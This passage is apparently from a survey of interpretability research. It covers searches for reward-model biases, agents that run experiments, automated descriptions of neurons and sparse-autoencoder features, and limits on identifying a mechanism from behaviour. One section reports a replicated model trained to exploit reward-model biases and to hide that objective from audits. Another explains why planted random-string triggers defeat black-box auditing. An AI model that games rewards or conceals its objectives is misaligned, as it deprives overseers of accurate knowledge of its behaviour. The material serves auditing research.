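A search based only on the reward would probably have dropped this line at once, since typos lower the reward and doubled words lower it further. But the judge preferred the version with doubled words 0% of the time, which is the best possible result on that measure. Pareto selection therefore tends to keep such a candidate, as long as enough others lower the reward even more. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward by 0.91, which corresponds to about a 71% chance that the badly spaced version wins.

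Triple spaces had a smaller effect, but the judge penalized them more, so neither description of the spacing is better on both measures. The two effects were measured on different small batches of prompts, so some of the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on the other topics, with 240 examples each, the reward model favoured them more often than not where users wanted conversational text, though not everywhere.

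None of the sampled responses that a judge model checked contained triple spaces, so the original scores provided no evidence about them. Varying the candidates can therefore help a search find features absent from its sample, but the search needs something similar to start from, which in this case was one typo.

### Special cases of a broader preference

For prompts about plausible but made-up events, the search returned the description "includes a brief quotation attributed to a named official or agency", with no citation. In one pair, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll only on its website. The original response says it can't provide information about specific articles. The edited response adds that the paper's editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said, "That's false."

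Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was just one way of making things up. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a broader description by hand: the response gives specific invented details and subtly false information about the event. Making a response fit this description raised its reward by 2.52 ± 0.51, enough for the version with invented details to win about 93% of the time, but the judge preferred that version in only 16% of pairs.

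The search had found a real effect but described it too narrowly. The selection rule does not favour the more general of two descriptions. Once a quotation scores well, variations on it are likely to be other kinds of quotation, and each can pass its test without anyone trying an invented date or statistic. To find out how far a preference extends, a researcher has to test examples that fit the broad description but not the narrow one.

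The description "invented details" may still be too narrow. Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model and four others on biases they had chosen themselves. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers without changing the rest. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The reward model may give higher scores to responses that sound well informed, which would explain both this result and the one for invented details, but neither experiment tests that description directly.

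### Whether extra rounds help

Several rounds cost more effort to set up than one, so Wang and colleagues compared them with the same total of 320 candidates per topic. One search ran for five rounds with four variations per survivor, another for three rounds with eight, and the last tested all its candidates in a single round. Their score for a set of biases, sorted from the largest effect to the smallest, is

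Σ R(Aᵢ) × (1 − the highest similarity between Aᵢ and any earlier Aⱼ).

Two biases that each add one point to the reward would count as 2 if they had nothing in common, but only 1.1 if their similarity were 0.9.

The five-round search did best and the single-round search did worst. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation, so they don't treat the ranking as settled. The longer searches also had an advantage unrelated to better ideas, because they retested each surviving candidate on newly sampled prompts in every round. This could eliminate candidates that had scored well by chance. The single-round search chose its final ten based on one measurement each. Retesting its best candidates before the final choice would show how much of the gap comes from retesting.

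Wang and colleagues also planted biases to test whether the proposer would find them. They added a bonus to a reward model's scores whenever a response opened with a word like "Sure" or contained section headers or a list. They subtracted the same amount from the scores of a copy that stood in for the judge, and added random noise to both sets of scores. The proposer still suggested the "Sure" openings when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which suggests that it names conspicuous features whether or not they track the scores.

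How often the feature occurred mattered more. The proposer did best when many responses had the feature and many didn't. With only ten trials per setting, these rates are rough. Five successes, for instance, are compatible with a true rate between about 24% and 76%. The experiment also stopped after the proposal step, so it doesn't measure how often the whole search recovers a planted bias.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

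In these searches, a fixed program decides what to test and when. An agent here is a language model that makes those decisions itself. *FIND* was an early attempt to measure how well agents do this, using functions whose correct descriptions were already known. Some functions did arithmetic, some manipulated strings, some responded to a concept, and some mapped things to facts about them, such as countries to their capitals.

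GPT-4 was the strongest agent in 2023, but its success depended heavily on how much detail the test required. For string functions, its descriptions were good enough to pick out the right input-output pair from three options 82% of the time, but its code exactly reproduced 23% of the functions. For numeric functions, its code came close enough 33% of the time.

In one published example, the function was about 9.7 for low inputs and 0.7 for high ones, with a steep drop between about 4 and 8. GPT-4 found both plateaus and then tested every whole number from −50 to 50. It described the overall shape correctly but placed the drop between −6 and 0 and reported a value of 0.7 from there on, although it had just received 8.05 for an input of 5.

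Agents also started from a narrow set of inputs. They tended to try words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. On the functions that respond to concepts, GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time when it chose all its own words. Given ten starting words, two of them relevant, it succeeded 89% of the time, whether or not it also ran its own experiments. The main difficulty was therefore finding a relevant example. Experiments helped more on the factual relations, where success rose from 74% with the examples alone to 92% with examples and experiments together.

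Agents have improved a great deal since then, and in evaluations from 2026, more of the failures come after an agent has proposed an explanation. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small networks with known internal structure. The agents could record and alter activations, which gave them far more than black-box access, but they followed the same cycle of observing, proposing an explanation and testing it. With the stronger models, the first explanation usually fitted the observations. Failures more often came later, because the agent's test plan was incomplete, its code crashed, or it left explanations unresolved.

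The agent's skill at each step also varied with the underlying model. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent was again better at broad classification than at detailed description. Claude put 79% of the networks' components into the correct one of five broad categories, whereas always guessing the most common category would have been right 44% of the time. Its specific descriptions averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

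Interpreting the results is a separate problem from running the tests. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where an agent using a small Gemini model failed to discover hidden laws. In one physics task, the agent chooses two masses and the distance between them, receives a force, and has to infer an altered law of gravity. The agent's most common mistake on the physics tasks was to make claims that its own data didn't support. On a set of chemistry tasks, its most common mistake was to consider too few explanations. In about a quarter of the failures on both sets of tasks, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its explanation but kept the explanation.

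Yu and colleagues address this problem by keeping a running record of every hypothesis and the observations that support or conflict with it. The agent generates four new hypotheses at a time and consults the record to choose one. Under the same limits on experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 21% on the chemistry tasks and 20% on the physics tasks, relative to the best rival method. A similar record might have prevented GPT-4's mistake about trains.

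### Training a model on the results of the tests

A search normally discards what it learned about proposing descriptions when it moves on to new inputs. *RewardExplainer* uses the test results to train a reusable model, the explainer. Given a prompt and two responses, the explainer lists response behaviours, called "mechanisms", that might explain why one response scored higher, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

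The explainer first learns from 4,825 examples written by GPT-4o. It then generates candidates for 4,000 pairs of responses, and a rewriter tests each candidate in both directions. Write y_H and y_L for the higher- and lower-scoring responses, and r for the reward model's score. A candidate succeeds if

r(y_L with the behaviour added) > r(y_L) and r(y_H with the behaviour removed) < r(y_H).

The successes become preferred answers, and an equal number of failures become rejected ones. Further training then makes the explainer more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. The table shows how often a behaviour passed in both directions on 300 new pairs, for the smallest of the three explainers.

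| Target reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Feedback helped in every case, but more than half of the behaviours still failed. The test is also lenient, because a change of even 0.01 points in the right direction counts. If edits moved scores up and down at random, about a quarter of the behaviours would pass in both directions.

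A description that passes both ways can still name the wrong property. In one published example, the question is why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response says first that cattle have wings or the ability to fly, then that they can't naturally fly. To make it answer "directly", the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Directness may account for some of the rise, but the edit also gave a muddled response a clearly correct answer.

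*RewardExplainer* also used the descriptions to repair reward models. GPT-4o added suspect behaviours, such as padding and prestigious-sounding language, to responses that people had rejected. The reward models were then trained on these examples alongside ordinary ones. RM-Mistral's accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data alone raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

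### Descriptions that are merely easy to edit

All of these methods favour properties that a rewriter can add or remove cleanly. Wang and colleagues told their proposer to avoid attributes that need major changes to a response, and *RewardExplainer* requires behaviours that a small edit can switch on or off. This is reasonable because a large edit changes many things at once. But such a rule will usually exclude properties like "explains the idea more accurately" and keep ones like "adds a brief clarification in parentheses".

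The scores add to this preference. Wang and colleagues' 17 final candidates included ending with "Hope this helps!" and using long, multi-sentence bullet points. Rewriting raised the share of responses with the closing phrase from 0% to 99.7%, but the share with long bullets rose only from 30% to 77%. If each property were worth one point wherever it occurred, the measured effects would be about 1.0 for the phrase and 0.48 for the bullets. Dividing each measured effect by the change in how often the property occurs would correct this, provided the edits didn't affect the score in any other way.

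Over several rounds, a small advantage of this kind can decide which candidates are revised into new ones. *RewardExplainer* goes further and trains the explainer on the outcomes, so the explainer may partly learn what its rewriter is good at. Wang and colleagues used a different rewriter for the final test, which gives some protection against this.

### When to stop

Wang and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance, which is simple and prevents stopping just when the results look good. Agents usually decide for themselves when to stop. Khan and colleagues' agent moves on as soon as its own test supports its explanation, so a weak test ends the investigation early. Yu and colleagues interrupt the agent the first time it tries to submit an answer and show it the complete record. It can then revise the answer, run more experiments if its budget allows, or submit the same answer again.

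Researchers can reasonably stop revising a description when neither broader nor narrower versions do better on fresh inputs. They then test it once on held-out data. If it fails and they revise it in response, they have used the held-out data as part of the search and need new data for the next test.

Another useful check before stopping is how well the final descriptions together predict the scores of ordinary, unedited responses. Explaining the scores requires this check, though a search for faults can skip it because a rare fault may still matter. A list of only triple spaces and "Hope this helps!" would not help predict them, since the ordinary responses contained neither.

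## Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it

The black box can also be one small part of a network, such as a neuron, whose activation is a single number that the network recomputes for every token it reads. Researchers look for a description of the texts that activate the neuron, as they would for the inputs that get high outputs from a whole model. The same steps work for the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations. In both cases, researchers have still only found an association between inputs and a number.

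### Explaining and simulating

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated these steps in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. A program runs 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and finds the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 writes a short explanation from these texts and the neuron's activation on each token. Then GPT-4, acting as a simulator, reads the explanation and a text and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. If the explanation is "years", for example, the simulator should predict a high activation on "1984" and almost none elsewhere. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

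The method produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but most scored poorly. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147, even though the texts used for scoring were chosen to include some that activated each neuron most strongly. About 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI's summary describes most of these neurons as "not very interesting". Scores were also much lower when the model under study was larger.

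A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and then no short explanation will fit it. Bills and colleagues therefore searched for combinations of neurons that are easier to explain. They started from a random combination, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the combination to fit the explanation better, and repeated both steps. In layer 10, this raised the average score to 0.718. But the search selects combinations that GPT-4 can describe, so a high score is not evidence that the network uses them.

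### What an activation does

This kind of explanation describes what activates a neuron but not what effect the neuron then has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the network count sentences. In either case, the texts that activate it most strongly would be the same, and so would its description.

Activation patching tests what a neuron does by replacing its activation with the one it has on another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input s and records the neuron's activation, a(s), then runs the network on a base input b, setting the neuron's activation to a(s) and computing the rest as usual. Any difference from the ordinary output on b is an effect of that replacement.

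*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron that supposedly represents years. The base input is "The year after 2023 is" and the source input is "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the part of the network that produces the answer, replacing its activation on the base input with its activation on the source input should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron may still respond to years, but the network doesn't rely on it alone for this task.

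Bills and colleagues did have a score that involved the output. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the network's next-token probabilities moved. If d_sim is the average movement from this replacement and d_mean is the movement from fixing the neuron at its average value, the score is

1 − d_sim / d_mean.

An explanation that predicts the activations perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average activation scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect score wouldn't identify the neuron's function, because it would show only that the predicted activations can replace the real ones without changing the model's output.

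### An audit of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each word fit the explanation.

On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the words that fitted its explanation (precision), and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. So the explanations were informative, but a user who relied on one would often be wrong. The test counts any activation above zero, which makes it harder to pass than a test that counts only strong activations.

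Some of the errors show what the neuron was responding to. One neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days of the week that didn't follow "on". Another, described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on "drastic" and "major" as on "negligible" and "minor". Huang and colleagues found at least six cases of neurons responding to opposites like this among 100 explanations they inspected. For most of the other explanations, the neuron also responded to something coherent but unrelated to the explanation.

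An explanation can make these errors and still score highly because the original score used only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about "2001", but if one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the score will almost never reflect the mistake.

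For the second test, Huang and colleagues grouped explanations by concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and chose two tasks for each concept that GPT-2 XL always got right. One task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They patched neurons with values from the same sentence about another country and counted how often the answer changed to that country's capital. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they patched groups of neurons, starting with those whose explanations scored highest for that concept.

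On most tasks, patching these neurons changed the answer about as often as patching the same number of random neurons. It did better than random on numbers, but still changed the answer much less often than patching neurons chosen simply by how much more active they were on the relevant words than on other words in the test sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. Correlation with a concept could therefore identify neurons that mattered better than the written explanations did, when Huang and colleagues measured it on the words the task depended on.

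No neuron could change the answer by itself in any of the tasks. An explanation might therefore correctly describe what activates a neuron and still fail the test, because the network stores the concept in hundreds of neurons.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern an old model and the first version of the method. Later researchers mostly describe sparse-autoencoder features, which are meant to separate the concepts that a single neuron mixes together. Their methods are also cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Descriptions of what activates a feature have improved too. In one large autoencoder from 2024, about two-thirds of the features that researchers could test scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated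 test of interpretability. But a more accurate summary of the top texts still depends on which texts the researcher collected.

### One neuron in three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much this choice can matter. BERT's final layer represents a sentence by 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. Any one of three datasets would have supported a confident description of neuron 221, but each would have supported a different one. The Quora questions that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets or briefcases.

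To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four collections.

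Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. Different collections also occupy different regions, so each one contributes a different cluster of similar sentences to the top of the list. Annotators found patterns in 82% of sets for random directions, which combine all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, about as often as they did for real neurons. Annotators also introduced error, since some found patterns far more readily than others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly found that random baselines remain competitive with trained autoencoders on four standard measures.

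Despite the illusion, BERT's neurons do track some things consistently. About 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token showed a trend in all four collections, with the token becoming steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose. In any single collection, the share was between 23% and 30%, so most of the trends found in one collection don't hold in all the others.

A pattern shared by a neuron's top examples is more convincing when the examples come from varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, using a large mixture of text from many sources. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two of these sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one type of text.

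### Weak and missing activations

Top examples can also mislead within a single collection of texts. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 50,000 texts. Its activation is 9 on 30 texts about songs and 5 on the other 970, which all begin with a date. The top 20 texts are all about songs, so a description based on them mentions only songs. But the texts that begin with a date account for about 95% of the neuron's total activation, and may account for most of its influence on the network. One of the scoring methods on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, therefore draws its test passages from different levels of activation, including weak ones.

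A list of activating texts also omits texts that should have activated the feature but didn't. A feature that seems to detect harmful requests might respond to only some of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this for a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 model. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages and asked for ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They used passages instead of a written description of the feature because a wrong description could make a sensitive feature score low.

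Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that really responds to 70% of similar passages would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but it would hardly ever score 0.2 or less.

The new passages might have failed to activate a feature because they were bad imitations. To check this, people compared passages with the originals without knowing the source of each passage. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. So the features did miss text that, to a person, looks the same as text that activates them.

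One known cause is that an autoencoder can save space by leaving a general "math" feature inactive whenever a more specific "algebra" feature is active. The description "math" would then fit every text that activates the general feature but wrongly include texts about algebra. Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, perhaps for this reason. The measured sensitivities may be too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when a passage was shortened, leaving only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled.

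### Looking for counterexamples

Random texts are weak tests of a description because nearly all of them are irrelevant to it. The description "days of the week" would correctly predict no activation on a recipe, but so would many wrong descriptions. A sentence about posting "on Facebook" is a much better test for the neuron that Huang and colleagues studied. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for such near misses by choosing sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad. They also improved descriptions by splitting them into components, so that one description can cover several unrelated triggers, and by revising them over several rounds.

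Another approach adds a suspected trigger to a text. Researchers sometimes label a feature "reasoning" because it is more active when a model reasons step by step, but such passages also contain characteristic words, and the feature might respond to those. If adding a word like "therefore" to a text with no reasoning activates the feature, the label is wrong. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with counterexamples guided by a language model. It also argues on theoretical grounds that such labels are suspect, because training for sparsity can favour stable cues over the more varied activity that accompanies them.

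A description that survives these attempts is a better account of what activates the feature, but it could still be useless for predicting the effect of increasing the feature's activation.

### Describing a feature by its effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe features by the words they make more or less likely. A feature corresponds to a direction v, a list of numbers that the feature adds to the network's internal state when it is active. At the end of the network, a matrix W_U converts the internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One of their methods, VocabProj, applies this last step directly to the feature:

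w = W_U LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm rescales the numbers as the network normally does before this step. A language model then writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in w. This is cheap because it needs only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores everything that the layers in between might do to v. The other method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the network on 32 random passages, holds the feature at a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

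Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these with descriptions based on top activating texts, using one test for inputs and one for outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first group had a higher average activation, by any margin. For outputs, the network wrote one set of texts with the feature turned up and one set with each of two random features turned up. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

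Descriptions from activating texts usually did better on inputs, and descriptions from effects did better on outputs, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all the evidence generally worked best, except on inputs, where the best method generated several descriptions from activating texts and kept the one that best predicted activation, much as Summarize and Score does. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) had also found that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on interventions.

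The inputs that activate a feature and its effects on the output can together suggest a role that neither would suggest alone. For example, one feature activates on passages about competition in business and finance, but turning it up makes the model write about war, which suggests that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 features whose input-based and effect-based descriptions had both passed their tests, the two descriptions were similar for 41 features and covered complementary aspects for 23. For another 23, the effect-based description was a more general version of the input-based one. The remaining 13 had no clear relation.

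Knowing a feature's effects can also help researchers find its inputs. Up to 29% of the features in some autoencoders for Gemma 2 were "dead", meaning no text in the researchers' collection activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the network's running internal state, but only 9% of those in the output of individual layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token with no context, so it isn't clear that the features do anything in ordinary text.

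Even with the best descriptions, the judge picked the right texts only about 66% of the time for features of the running internal state, and 45–50% for features of individual layers. Both methods also describe a feature in terms of vocabulary, so they don't suit features that track something like a token's position.

### Reading the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe each feature by comparing its weights with the parts of the network it reads from and writes to, without using example texts. The comparison with W_U works much like VocabProj. They count a feature as coherent if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning, and its influence is concentrated on few tokens.

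By this measure, about 24% of features in a small Gemma 2 model and 26% in a larger one promoted a coherent group of tokens. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median values in one layer. In a Llama model, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last. Many early features instead activated on coherent groups of input tokens, so a description based only on promoted tokens would miss what they do.

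Liu and Deng tested these predictions by switching off each coherent feature and, for comparison, an incoherent one from the same layer that was active at the same place and had weights of similar size. Switching off the coherent feature changed the associated token's score more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and 0.02 to 0.13 for incoherent ones.

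Other features mainly affect attention, the part of the network that lets one token draw on information from earlier ones. A feature might make a later token attend to a date without making any date more likely as the next word. Liu and Deng identified features whose weights suggested a strong influence on attention in the next layer. They compared those that direct where a token attends with matched features. In the median pair, switching off the identified feature changed the token's attention at least 43 times as much as switching off its match. A description such as "mentions dates" could be accurate for a feature like this and reveal nothing about its role.

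The experiments used only the prompt that activated each feature most strongly, so they don't show whether weaker activations have the same effects. They also traced a feature's influence on attention only as far as the next layer. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a feature's direction without collecting activating texts. This saves computation, but somebody still has to check the description against what the feature does. A network's answer usually depends on many features acting together over many layers, and an accurate description of each one wouldn't explain how they combine.

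## Why matching a model's behaviour does not identify its mechanism

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out the alternatives. Even when a description predicts a model's output on every input that researchers have tried, many different models would fit the same results. Some of those models would give different outputs on untried inputs, so testing better-chosen inputs can rule them out. Others would give the same output on every possible input but compute it differently, and no behavioural test can rule those out.

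### Models that differ on untested inputs

To decide between two explanations of a model's behaviour, a researcher looks for an input on which they make different predictions. One such input can be enough. If the explanations disagree about a share ε of inputs, the chance that n random inputs include none of the disputed cases is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If two explanations predict different outputs on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 500 inputs has a more than 99% chance of including at least one where they differ, so a sample of that size is almost always enough to decide between them.

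Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. Suppose a model gives an abnormal response to one input in a million. A random sample of 100,000 inputs will contain no example about 90% of the time, and a sample of a million will contain none 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about three million inputs. An auditor who finds nothing abnormal in 100,000 inputs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 30 in a million. Even at a rate of one in a million, a product that answers 100 million similar queries a day would give about 100 abnormal responses in that time.

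If the auditor can guess enough about the trigger to collect inputs in which it is 1,000 times as common, about 3,000 of them give the same 95% chance. But somebody who plants a trigger on purpose can make it practically impossible to guess. If it is a string of twelve random lower-case letters, trying every possibility at a million queries per second would take about 3,000 years. An input containing the trigger would distinguish the model that has it from the model that doesn't, but an auditor has almost no chance of finding that input without other information, such as the training data or the weights.

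### A model trained to conceal its objective

Training can also make a model's answers less revealing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on invented documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations or encouragement to vote. They then used preference training to favour answers that exploited many of these biases over answers that exploited few, but left five biases out of this step. Finally, they trained the model to resist attempts to reveal its objective.

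The five omitted biases help distinguish two explanations. A model that had picked up a few dozen separate habits in preference training would not be expected to exploit biases it had only read about. A model that had learned to do whatever reward models favour would exploit those too. Preference training did increase exploitation of the omitted biases, which is evidence of a general objective. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew which inputs to try because they had chosen the objective.

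They then tried three black-box methods for uncovering it. In the first, Claude invented strategies for getting a confession and tried them in conversation. This worked before the concealment training but almost never afterwards, even when Claude knew what the biases were. The concealment training had used conversations of this kind, so the other two methods worked differently. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues had reported that these revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. In the replication, both rates were nearly zero.

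Each method had only 100 samples, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the text about an assistant. A method with a 1.2% success rate would have about a 30% chance of failing in all 100 samples, but one with an 11.4% success rate would almost never do so.

All three methods try to get the model to talk about its objective. The concealment training left the model's habits in place, and in one published conversation the assistant remarks that July has 31.0 days. A search for descriptions of the model's answers might therefore find the decimals or the film recommendations, but someone would still have to work out what the habits had in common. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't try such a search.

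Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary version of Llama. One of the 20 most active features was active both when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding decimals or by recommending films, and on the invented documents. In the ordinary model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning. They didn't have anyone audit the model without knowing the answer, so they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped.

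### Models that agree on every input

Trying more inputs can't help when two candidate networks give the same output for all of them, as with the invented networks that measure length by counting tokens or by reading the last position number. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two explanations E₁ and E₂,

P(E₁ | data) / P(E₂ | data) = [P(E₁) / P(E₂)] × [P(data | E₁) / P(data | E₂)].

If both explanations predict the same output for every input, the last ratio is 1 however much data the researcher collects, so the odds do not change. The researcher may still have good reasons from outside the behavioural data to favour one explanation, for example if networks of that design rarely learn to count.

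*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, for almost all causal models, observing a system isn't enough to determine what would happen if somebody intervened on it. Black-box access allows interventions, but only on the inputs.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares telling two networks apart to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Whether a researcher can distinguish two networks likewise depends on what the researcher can do to them.

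### When the hidden difference matters

As with the two networks that measure length, a difference in mechanism hardly matters to people who use a model unchanged, because networks that give the same output on every input also make the same errors and respond to the same rare triggers.

A difference in mechanism matters once somebody edits the network. Imagine two spam filters that agree on every message and flag any that contains a link. One has a single component that detects links, and the other has two, either of which is enough to flag the message. If an engineer removes one link detector from each filter, the first stops flagging messages with links, but the second still flags them.

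Further training can also make such models behave differently. Suppose two tiny models each multiply their input by two weights, f(x) = abx. One has a = 1 and b = 1, and the other has a = 10 and b = 0.1, so both return the input unchanged. Each is then trained for one step on the same example, an input of 1 with a desired output of 2. The step moves each weight against the gradient of ½(f(x) − 2)², with a step size of 0.01. The first model's weights become 1.01 and 1.01, so it now multiplies its input by 1.02. The second model's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, so it multiplies its input by 2.00. A developer could not have predicted this difference by testing the models' outputs before the step, however thoroughly.

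Claims about what a model represents also depend on its internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and outputs alone can't establish any of them. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Third, copying in activations from another input must be able to make the model mistake an input for one with the property.

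How much detail an explanation needs depends on its use. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, steering a model towards a concept may require only finding the group of activations that jointly carry it, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating that piece from related ones. Researchers don't always make clear how much they are claiming. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the same paper found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and it doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

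### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It uses "dead salmon" for a case where an analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its demonstration uses an untrained version of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, the activations are averaged over the words of each sentence, and the main directions of variation are tested for correlation with whether the review is positive.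 Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. These are deliberately not corrected for multiple testing, and according to the paper, the correlations would probably not survive a correction.

The same demonstration uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The probe predicts the sentiment of the reviews better than chance on sentences it was not trained on. Correcting for multiple testing may not help here, because the random network's activations can carry real information about sentiment.

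It is easiest to see why in the network's first step, which gives each word w a vector v(w). The vectors are random, but a word gets the same one each time. A probe with weights u, applied to the average over the n words of a sentence, calculates

u · (1/n) Σ v(wᵢ) = (1/n) Σ u · v(wᵢ).

The probe gives each word a score, u · v(w), and averages the scores. Training can choose u so that "superb" scores high and "terrible" scores low. With 768 numbers in each vector, the probe can generally set the scores of up to 768 words independently. Later layers mix the words together at random, but they don't necessarily destroy this information.

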